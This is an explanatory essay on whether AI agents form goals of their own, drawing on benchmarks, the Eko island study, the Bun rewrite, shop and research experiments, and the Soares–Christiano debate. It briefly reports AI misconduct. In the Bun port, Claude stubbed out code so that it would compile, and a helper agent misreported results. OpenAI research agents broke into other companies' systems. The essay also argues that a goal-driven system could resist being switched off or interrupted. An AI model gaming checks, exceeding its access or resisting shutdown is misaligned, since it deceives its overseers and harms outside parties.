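In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the test's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

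The two scores come from the same model on the same set of games. On the Standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning it did. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Much of the difference was apparently that Astra lacked a way to retain what it had already worked out on the Standard harness, which OpenAI could add without changing the model. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% came from a newer model, but the scores don't show which part of its training helped.

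With the Provider Adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep using more actions than people because they needed far more exploration, even in games they solved. It now says that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

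The human score of 100% doesn't mean that a typical person would finish every game. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for the test if at least two of them finished it. But those people had no practice, while a developer could train a model on thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* gives a reason to suspect that this kind of training happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't mention the numbering or the benchmark. The foundation keeps the scored games private and deliberately made them unlike the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

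ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have a narrow format and "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and that they lack the open-endedness of the real world. The closed-ended goals are the main limitation for judging whether a machine would decide to build a car. Astra has shown that a machine can work out the goal of an unfamiliar game, often in fewer moves than a person, but its scores can't show whether it would think of a game worth making.

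### How people and models look for the goal

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked paid volunteers to think aloud while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with public records of AI systems playing the same games. Most of the comparisons use 119 successful games by models with one of three harnesses.

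People and models did many of the same things. Both compared the games to familiar ones, and both sometimes worked out a rule before seeing it operate. One volunteer decided that a green spot was the exit and walked towards it before anything on the screen had confirmed this.

People and models seemed to differ more when they didn't know what to do. People had at least one guess about a level's goal on 36 of the 57 recorded occasions when they were unsure of it, and the models had one on 79 of 83. In one game, a Claude model noted that it didn't know the goal, then considered lining a shape up with a target or fitting it into a template. People were more willing to explore something unfamiliar without a hypothesis, which made up 40.6% of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7% of the models'.

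That last gap may not be real. The researchers put another 35.5% of the models' information-gathering in a mixed category, which combined free exploration, testing an idea and following up surprises. If most of it included some free exploration, the models explored freely about as much as people did. The harnesses probably also influenced the results, since one includes an instruction to form and test hypotheses. And models write down far more of their reasoning than people say out loud, so people may have had guesses they never mentioned.

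The study also leaves out failed games. People who gave up on a level and models that got stuck may have explored differently. Still, it would matter if models were less inclined to explore without a hypothesis. Benz, for example, learned to ride a bicycle before he had an idea about motor transport to test.

### Thirteen agents alone on an island

Cloos and colleagues at MIT wanted to see what a capable agent does when it has no task and no designed reward. They gave a coding assistant, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, control of a body on a simulated island with hills, a tall rock called the Spire, twelve cubes, a movable rock and a ring. The agent, which they named Eko, reads a text description of its surroundings and can walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. They ran thirteen copies separately for 30 hours each.

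Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the agent's working context. Only the files in the agent's workspace survived, including one for what had happened and another for what it had learned.

The agents built towers, climbed hills, spelled out names and laid out constellations. One turned the ring into a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at a triangle of cubes. Another surrounded a monument with eight cubes and tried to hop all the way round without touching the ground. Agent 12 hardly climbed at all. For 25 sessions in a row, it checked its list of earlier figures and drew a new one on the ground.

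The agents invented these goals in a fairly strong sense, since the island has no score, ending or winning position, and so no hidden goal to find. But basketball, bowling and the Southern Cross are not new ideas. The agents knew them from human writing and worked out how to recreate them with twelve cubes and a ring.

### How much the researchers supplied

It is less clear that the agents had no instructions. The researchers gave each one a personality file that said "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily." It also said that the agent loved exploring and learning. Multiplayer.it's *Agenti IA lasciati soli su un'isola virtuale hanno iniziato a 'giocare'* reports the worry that this description steered the agents' behaviour.

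Cloos and colleagues tested this by running five more agents without the personality file and with a much shorter system prompt. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This is good evidence that the words "naturally curious" were not the main cause of that range, although with five agents a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed.

However, the shorter version kept two other things that might have mattered:

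- Language models often finish a turn and wait for the user. Whenever an Eko agent did this, the software replied: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
- The template for the memory file asked the agent to record techniques, label its hypotheses and note what would confirm or refute them. An agent that reads this at the start of every session has a strong hint that it should be finding things out.

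The hourly restart may have helped too. In longer sessions the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. So the agents could think of something to do, but they didn't reliably keep doing so without help from the software. If that help is the further component that separates following instructions from inventing goals, it is simple to add, since it consists of a timer and two sentences.

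A sceptic could go further and say that the agents still had a hidden goal, which was to work out what the researchers wanted. In early runs, before the researchers sealed off the computer system, some agents concluded from the folders around them that they were in an experiment and began to write notes about its purpose. Even the word "Begin" might suggest to a language model that someone expects something. The same doubt applies to people, since the Chicago art students with their 27 objects also knew that somebody would look at their drawings.

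Researchers could reduce the doubt by varying what the agent can infer about its audience. They could tell some agents that nobody will ever read the records, and others that the operators would prefer them to use as little computing time as possible. If an agent in the second group kept building towers, the towers would be harder to explain as an attempt to please the operators.

Cloos told Czech Television that agents such as Claude Code can explore and set their own goals when people let them, but that this doesn't mean they always do so of their own will (ČT24, *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*).

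### What the agents learned

After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent four one-hour tasks on a fresh copy of the island. They gave the same tasks to thirteen agents with empty memory files. Both groups used the same model, so any difference had to come from what the experienced agents had written down.

| Task | New agents | Agents with 30 hours on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 2 of 13 built more than two | 8 of 13 built more than two |
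| Get objects onto the Spire | 3.5 objects on average | 10.3 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | More than half failed | 3 of 13 failed |
| Build the tallest possible tower | Similar heights | Similar heights, but two agents managed only four blocks |

The researchers then deleted particular pieces of knowledge from the agents' files. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tasks didn't change. Another agent had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It built taller towers once the researchers removed that note. Agent 12 had noted as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing,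 which helps explain why it spent the time drawing.

Six agents also discovered that a block thrown in the middle of a jump goes much higher, because it keeps some of the jump's speed. The researchers didn't know about this rule. Another AI system, which they had used to write the island's code, had added it without being asked. When the researchers erased the trick from one agent's notes, getting a block onto the Spire took 19 minutes instead of one.

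So aimless activity produced useful knowledge, at least on a small island with tasks that resembled what the agents had already done. The experiment can't show that the agents learned this because they chose their own goals. To test that, Cloos and colleagues would have needed a group that spent 30 hours on assigned tasks, such as climbing each hill in turn. That group might have learned just as much, or it might have missed the jump trick because nobody would have thought to assign it.

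### Children, other models and a doubt about play

Developmental psychologists have made a similar case for children's play. Studies that Cloos and colleagues cite found that preschoolers explore more when the evidence leaves a cause unclear, and that they sometimes design tests to separate the possible causes. One Eko agent did much the same. After reaching a ledge that should have been too high, it removed one of the blocks beneath it and tried again to find out how high it could climb. Another agent wrongly decided that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, which could not have made a difference because the island has no air.

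The comparison with children supports the idea that exploring for its own sake is a good way to learn how things work. It is weaker evidence about where big ambitions come from. A child who wants to know which lever opens a box got that question from seeing the box, and can answer it within minutes.

Agents running on other companies' models tried a much narrower range of activities with the same freedom. The researchers ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, all with the full personality file. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and the GPT-5.5 group spent more of its time resting or tidying files. Within the Claude family, the stronger models played more. Over ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the much smaller Haiku 4.5 on each of the study's four signs of play, as judged by another Claude model.

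The Claude results fit the scaling claim, since the more capable model came up with more on its own, but the GPT-5.5 results fit it badly. GPT-5.5 is also very capable, and if general ability were enough, we would expect it to find more to do than rest. How a developer trains a model to behave probably matters a good deal, and the coding assistant around the model, which also differed between the groups, may matter too. None of these comparisons isolates the amount of training on bounded tasks, which the scaling claim is about.

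Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed by the study but wanted more evidence about the mental processes behind the behaviour. According to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*, she told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing but that the paper doesn't establish it. Cloos and colleagues also say that their account describes behaviour, not what goes on inside the model.

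An observer can see that an agent set up bowling pins without knowing whether it enjoys bowling. But Yiu's doubt matters for predicting what these agents would do in other settings. Human writing contains many descriptions of castaways, sandcastles and invented games. If the agents were drawing on these, they might have much less to draw on in a setting such as a chemical plant, where few people have described what to do with free time.

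### When a goal costs something

Nothing on the island forced an agent to judge whether a goal was worth pursuing. The cubes came back every hour, a failed tower had no consequences, and no other use of the time was more urgent. Agents did drop goals that weren't working. One threw the ring into the sea and said it would turn to something "achievable and meaningful", a heart of blocks in memory of the ring. But if the heart had been a poor idea, nobody would have been worse off, and the agent couldn't have found out.

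Benz put years of work and his wife's dowry into his idea. A fair test of an agent's judgement would also make it commit limited resources to its choice. Researchers could give it a fixed budget of money and computing time, let it propose ten projects and have it commit most of the budget to one. Experienced people could rank the ten proposals separately, though they would sometimes be wrong about the best one, like the visitors who ignored the car at the Paris exhibition. Scientists face the same difficulty when they choose a research question, and AI systems have begun to do parts of that work.

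The Eko study also barely covers revising a final goal. One agent came close when it cancelled its claimed record of 50 juggling cycles, having checked the timing and realised that the cube had never really left its hands. It had changed its standard for what counted as juggling but kept its reasons for doing it. The researchers had also marked the personality file as read-only, so an agent was not supposed to rewrite it even if it no longer wanted to be curious.

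Such a change would be hard to recognise. Someone who gives up the violin for the piano may have changed what she ultimately wants, or may have wanted to make music all along. One test is to provide the supposed final goal without the activity meant to achieve it. If a violinist says she plays for the money and keeps playing after a large inheritance, she was probably playing for something else. Researchers could test an agent the same way by giving it a finished tower and seeing whether it still builds. The answer would matter most for an agent that keeps its aims across tasks and users, but the Eko agents had only one island and no users.

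The agents also could not attempt anything on the scale of a car, because the island reset every hour. An agent could carry a technique or a plan into the next session, but not a half-finished building.

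## Carrying out a long project and inventing what it needs

Benz's project took years, and length alone makes a project harder. Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. It will complete a 100-step project about 37% of the time, but a 1,000-step project only about once in 23,000 attempts.

### Catching mistakes

The odds improve a great deal if the system can notice and repair its own mistakes. In a simple model,

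chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

where e is the chance of an error at each step, c is the share of errors that the system catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps. If it catches nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an error behind, and it completes 1,000 steps about 37% of the time.

| Errors per 100 steps | Share caught and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
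|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 50% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| 5 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The system in the last row makes five times as many errors as the others, but it still performs better than the one that catches only 90% of its errors.

In the formula, making a tenth as many errors helps exactly as much as missing a tenth as many, but in practice it is often easier to improve the checking. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors will together miss only 9% if their misses are independent, and neither has to be better at the work than the person who did it. Checking also matters more when nobody knows the right answer beforehand. Benz, for example, could only learn about dynamo ignition by building versions and recognising that they didn't work.

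The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, that every uncaught error is fatal and that repairs never cause new errors. Real projects usually tolerate more errors than this. Benz's cars, for example, ran for years with a flywheel he had laid flat for a mistaken reason. Errors also cluster. A system that makes no errors on half its projects and two per 100 steps on the other half has the same average error rate as before, but it completes 57% of 100-step projects instead of 37%. But clustering also means that a system that has misunderstood a project will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt, and a reviewer built on the same AI model may make the same mistake.

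### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to release memory by hand, and he was tired of going to sleep worrying about crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many memory mistakes before a program runs. But Sumner thought three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

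Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how he and a large number of AI agents did it in 11 days in May 2026. They used about 50 agent workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once, and the computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. Other agents worked out how long the program needed each piece of memory.
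2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. They then translated all 1,448 files. Two reviewing agents checked each change, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and their instructions told them to assume it was wrong.
4. Agents fixed about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported, and then worked through the failing tests.
5. Once every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner checked that the tests had really run, tried the program himself and merged the new code.

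At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and at that stage, Sumner writes, "absolutely none of it worked". Reviewing, compiling and testing the code got it working. Few projects start with a test suite like Bun's, which makes more than a million separate checks and, because it is written in TypeScript, could test the Rust version exactly as it had tested the Zig one.

Sumner himself caught other kinds of mistakes. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude started replacing the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which satisfied his literal request. Early on, agents that shared a set of files kept undoing each other's work. He read the output, noticed the problems and had Claude change the instructions for all the agents instead of repairing the code by hand.

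Some errors went unnoticed at first. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked before the port and then broke, all of which his team has since fixed. One came from translating a check in Zig into a similar-looking check in Rust. Rust removes that type of check, along with anything inside it, from the released version of a program. This check contained an instruction that the program needed, so the code worked in the developers' version but failed in the released one.

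Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so his estimate of a year's work deserves some caution. But outsiders can check that the port exists and runs. Claude Code has used it since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased version of Bun in his own copy of Claude Code.

By the definitions used here, the port was an enormous but bounded task. Sumner chose the goal, the old program showed what the new one should do, and the tests defined success before the agents began. The agents were like a workshop copying an existing car in a different metal, which would run into thousands of difficulties but never have to decide what a car is for. The port is strong evidence that a project's length alone doesn't stop current agents when they have a good test and someone is watching the process.

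### Running a shop

A shopkeeper has no test suite for checking whether a price is right. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers, while people handled the goods. The shop lost money in the first month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that sold online for $15, Claude replied that it would keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost.

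A second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, mostly ended the losses. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claude follow a procedure and check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. Staff could still talk the shop's agents into bad ideas, including a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months ahead, which American law forbids.

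Andon Labs also built a simulated version, which Backlund and Petersson describe in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The best model earned more on average than the one person who tried it, but every model failed in some runs. A model might make an ordinary mistake, such as misreading a delivery date, then build on it by concluding that the business had failed, and never recover. These failures didn't tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

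The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance jobs in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. People compared each result with the original professional's work. At launch in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure and the shop's early losses are poor guides to what agents can do now. They are more useful as a record of how agents fail at work that has to satisfy a client.

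### Hundreds of proofs

Mathematics tests invention more directly, because a proof of a long-open problem usually needs an idea that nobody has had. OpenAI had already announced several such results in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions that by May an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points.

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. We can't calculate a success rate from these numbers because one group can hold several papers and OpenAI may have left out correct but minor results.

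Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure, which used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Two of the best-known claims were exceptions: one about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and one about a case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. People edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. OpenAI didn't publish its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained.

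A long proof nearly fits the simple model of error, because one wrong step can invalidate it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports, citing Retraction Watch, that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

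OpenAI supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. This catches close to 100% of errors in the logic, but it doesn't establish that the formal statement means what a mathematician would take it to mean, or that the result is interesting. Where there is no Lean version, mathematicians have to read the paper, which takes time, and some of the writing is hard to follow. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*, which relays an article from The Conversation, one mathematician looked up a problem he had long found interesting and said he would have rejected the paper immediately as a referee because he couldn't follow it. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings.

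If even a fair share of the results hold up, the claim that machines cannot invent a missing part will be hard to defend. But the conditions were favourable, because mathematicians had already decided which problems were worth solving and stated most of them precisely, and a failed attempt wasted only some computing time.

### Research without an answer key

Of the activities that have been measured, scientific research is the closest to inventing a car. The researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, build whatever the experiment needs and recognise when an approach has failed.

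Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so it couldn't look up the answers. The first question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. For the second, the agent had to design a way to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a model for tables was prepared for. It had six days for each question, with $3,000 of credit for running the model, rented processors and full access to the web. The researchers who had written each unpublished paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the same question as they would a conference submission.

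The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote the papers. People fixed one fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed their collaborators beforehand. Nine of the 11 who answered the relevant question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

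The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They had no complaint about the agents' first ideas, which resembled their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, and dropped them after weak results. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then, with 110 hours left, set out to show that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called the step from a few failed attempts to that conclusion "a huge leap".

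Both agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including one that could see only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less rather than finding better data or a new approach.

The simple model treats catching an error and repairing it as one event, but here reviewers caught errors that the agents didn't repair. If reviewers notice 90% of the errors and the agent properly repairs one in ten of those, c is only 9%. The agents did much better with small mistakes. Five times, a helper agent misreported a result, and the main agent caught it every time. The agents could tell that a number was wrong, but they rarely concluded that the whole plan was wrong, even though a reviewer kept telling them that the paper was weak.

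Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't be sure the AI reviewers were any good. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

More time would probably not have helped much. Neither agent spent even half of its credit for running the model, although both could check the balance and were encouraged to spend it. When the researchers repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, that agent instead spent all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one properly. It found a dataset with real changes in it, which the Claude agent had hardly used, but otherwise failed in similar ways.

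There are good reasons not to lean too heavily on the study:

- It covers two questions in one field.
- The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way.
- The agents had to hand in a paper. They couldn't stop and report that they had found nothing worth publishing.
- Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days. The original authors had spent months, and a doctoral student in a hurry might also have written a weak paper.
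- Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this, and they have released the reviews and many of the records.

Stronger models have also come out since, but the contrast with engineering is still striking. An earlier agent with a similar set-up had built and released an iPhone app on its own, and an app, like Bun, can be checked by seeing whether it runs.

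### Ideas before and after someone tries them

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford, experts compared research proposals from a language model and from human researchers without knowing which were which. They rated the model's ideas as more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a model or a person. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. The model's ideas had scored higher before they were carried out, but their scores fell further than those of the human ideas on every measure. This erased the model's lead, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

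The ideas came from a 2024 model, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date. But the pattern fits that of the 2026 agents, whose first hypotheses also impressed the experts. A proposal can sound original because nobody has found its flaws yet, and a judge who reads only proposals will miss this. Benz's car likewise had flaws that nobody found until the drive to Pforzheim.

### How much research the AI companies hand over

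OpenAI and Anthropic both report that agents now do a large part of their research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

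People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also notes that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents produce, but this is weaker evidence that people do the planning than it seems. The decision to build a car fits in one sentence while the design takes many drawings, so planning would be a small share of the output even if agents did all of it.

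Anthropic reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at AL5, where the system would also identify the problem, decide what work to do and put the solution into use.

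In this index, a system can lead a piece of work that somebody else thought of. The number also depends on Anthropic's own records, such as Slack messages, which Anthropic used its own models to rate. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in this and the lack of a standard method. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators, and Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes their access as comparable to an employee's. They could rate a sample of the same work. Until somebody does, the rise since February is probably more reliable than the level, because any steady bias in the ratings would affect both months.

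### Engines and other hardware

Physical engineering adds difficulties that software agents mostly avoid. An agent can replace a bad line of code in seconds, but it would have to wait a few weeks for a new casting if an engine block cracked.

One of the better-known examples is a small rocket engine that the Dubai company Leap 71 test-fired in 2024. The company's Noyron software generated the design, and the company says it took less than two weeks to get from the final specification to manufacturing. Noyron's developers had written physical and manufacturing rules into it. It isn't a language model, and it hadn't learned engineering by practising many tasks. People chose the thrust and the fuel, printed the engine in copper and ran the test.

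Of the work Benz did in his project, Noyron handled the detailed design, and did it very quickly once engineers had settled the requirements. It played no part in identifying the need for an engine, and the company's staff had to learn from the test and improve the rules. A language-model agent could in principle take over more of this work by ordering parts and reading test data, but a person would still have to mount the engine on the test stand.

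### Missing ability, permission or resources?

| Case | Who chose the goal | Who did the work | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | Sumner | Copies of Claude, with Sumner correcting the process | Tests, AI reviewers and Sumner |
| Office shop | Anthropic | Claude, with people handling the goods | Anthropic, from the accounts |
| Mathematics | Mathematicians who posed the problems, and OpenAI, which selected them | An unreleased OpenAI model | Lean for many proofs, OpenAI and outside mathematicians |
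| Two research questions | The original authors | Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 | The original authors |
| Rocket engine | Leap 71's engineers | Noyron, with people making the engine | Engineers at a test stand |

People chose the goal in every case, but that doesn't show that AI systems couldn't have chosen one. Sumner, for example, never asked Claude whether Bun should change languages.

What companies permit explains part of the pattern. At AL5, a system puts its own solution into use without human involvement, and a careful company would refuse to allow that even for a very capable system. The absence of such work is therefore weak evidence about ability. Companies can also permit less as systems become more capable. OpenAI restricted its research agents in July after some broke into other companies' systems, and again in August, when it had signs that its newest model might have critical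 hacking skills.

Long projects also depend on resources outside the model, which companies could supply without improving the model itself. The shop needed people to fill the shelves. The agents that ported Bun relied on a test suite that Bun's developers had built up over years, and would have done far worse on a program without one.

The two rejected papers are the best evidence that some ability is also missing. The agents had permission to start again and plenty of money and time left, but they carried on with plans that their own reviewers kept rejecting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but still has large gaps in judgement when choosing goals. Anthropic would benefit commercially from claiming more, which makes the admission more credible.

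It's less clear whether this is a difference in kind. In trial runs without extended reasoning, the same model reviewed the literature badly and wrote much worse papers, so more reasoning reduces at least part of the shortfall. Limited memory may also explain part of it. The agents acknowledged their instructions about how long to explore but later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues attribute partly to the harness repeatedly compressing the record of earlier work. Better memory would be an additional component, but a fairly ordinary one.

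To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the experiment and change one thing at a time. Some agents would get a more reliable memory. Others would be allowed to submit nothing, or would have their project reviewed halfway through by a fresh agent with the power to cancel it and start another. A group of doctoral students would get the same questions, budget and deadline. If the fresh agent usually cancelled the right projects, the original agents would have lacked a reviewer, a role that a second copy of the model could fill. If it let the same weak plans continue, or cancelled good and bad ones alike, the problem would lie in the model's judgement.

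## Whether skill at long projects brings purposes of its own

Anyone who works on a project for years has to return to its aim after each setback. The last step of the scaling claim is that systems able to do this will do it for aims of their own. That would follow if persisting toward an aim were the same as wanting it, and some researchers think the two are almost the same.

### Soares's argument from obstacles

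By 2023 many people had noticed that language models didn't seem to want anything, and some asked when those who had predicted goal-driven AI would change their minds. Nate Soares answered that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects of a new kind, and that these were more or less the same fact. His argument has five steps:

1. The world is large and keeps upsetting plans.
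2. Nobody can write a complete plan in advance, with a response to every surprise, because it would be too big.
3. Whatever succeeds anyway has to notice each obstacle, get round it and turn back towards its target. A system that picked a new target after each obstacle would rarely reach the first one.
4. Such a system brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", and he makes no claim about feelings.
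5. The target need not be the one that people trained the system for, or the one they asked for.

Bertha Benz's drive to Pforzheim illustrates the second step. If 20 things on the road could each have gone three ways, a plan for every combination would have needed 3^20 branches, or about 3.5 billion. She dealt with the fuel, the brakes and the hills as they came up, and after each one she continued towards Pforzheim.

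For the fourth step, Soares borrows an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but if one spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might well start describing it in terms of goals, whatever was going on inside it.

Soares admits that he gives even less argument for the fifth step. His evidence is human evolution. It selected people for leaving descendants, but they came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and once they were clever enough, they invented birth control. A trained system might similarly acquire a mix of goals that happened to go along with success in training. If it then pursued those goals persistently, a person who tried to switch it off would be an obstacle to them.

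*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a later page on the *If Anyone Builds It* site, distinguishes more carefully between tasks that need this kind of drive and tasks that don't. It says that a few simple drug discoveries might cure Alzheimer's disease without it, that this seems less likely for cancer, and that a cure for ageing would need a dogged and strategic system. So the link between skill and wanting depends on how hard the task is, and we can't infer it from the task's length. The agents that ported Bun kept going for 11 days, but much of their persistence came from a compiler, a test suite and Jarred Sumner.

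### Christiano's reply

Suppose a system is very good at working out which action would produce the most X, and adapts to every obstacle. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked what happens if a user then asks about Y instead. The system may work just as well towards Y, in which case the goal came from the prompt and people can change it by writing another.

Christiano wrote that arguments that AI is dangerous need a stronger kind of want, one that people can't control or safely test. He thought Soares had shown at most that a system must pursue a target while it works on a task, and had then drawn conclusions that require a purpose that outlasts the task. He also saw no reason why an unpredictable world should matter, since someone can ask for the best next action again after each surprise. One of Bertha's sons could have described the situation at every stop, and an adviser with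 no interest in reaching Pforzheim could have told them what to do.

Something has to keep asking for the next step, though, and in an AI agent the harness does this. Whether the system has a lasting goal can therefore depend on whether we count the harness as part of it. A model on its own may have none, while the same model in a harness that prompts it every minute for the next step towards X may pursue X for weeks. Someone else in the discussion compared this to companies, which reach long-run goals although no part of them needs to want those goals. The comparison is good but only partly reassuring, since a company can be hard to stop even when none of its employees cares much about what it does.

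Some of Soares's defenders thought Christiano had changed the subject. Soares had claimed only that a system good at getting X must want something, not that it must want X. A woman who explains how to rob a bank need not want to rob one, but she has some reason for answering, perhaps that she likes to be helpful. By analogy, a system that answers very hard and varied questions would have goals too, and "answer the question" might not be the main one. But the analogy is largely circular, because the woman, as a person, had wants before anybody asked her anything. A system whose only stable feature was working on the current request would answer just as well.

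Being able to pursue goals is also different from having one. A person can take up almost any goal for an afternoon without giving her life to it. A chess program plans many moves ahead, but if its opponent knocks over the board, it does nothing. One participant in the dispute compared many human wants to an apple-pie business that opens when pies make a profit and closes without a struggle when they don't. Another replied that the owner's wish for money and status lasts much longer than the business. Benz had some wants he gave up easily and others he held on to. He settled for batteries when the dynamo failed, but he quarrelled with his managers and left the board over his car designs.

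Christiano seems right about the first four steps. They give good reason to expect that a system able to finish hard projects will persist with its goal during a project, but they don't show that it will keep that goal in the next one. Even a goal assigned by someone else can cause trouble, though. A system that strongly pursues today's task has a reason to avoid interruption until it finishes, even if it would readily switch to another task tomorrow.

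One sceptic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI systems could write novels that blinded judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If so, he was 85% confident that systems about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it, which puts the chance of both at roughly 60%. The date has passed, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the forecast remains unsettled. A result in favour of the AI novels wouldn't have ended the argument. Others in the discussion pointed out that "tool-like" was the disputed part, and nobody had said how to measure it.

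### The stadium builder

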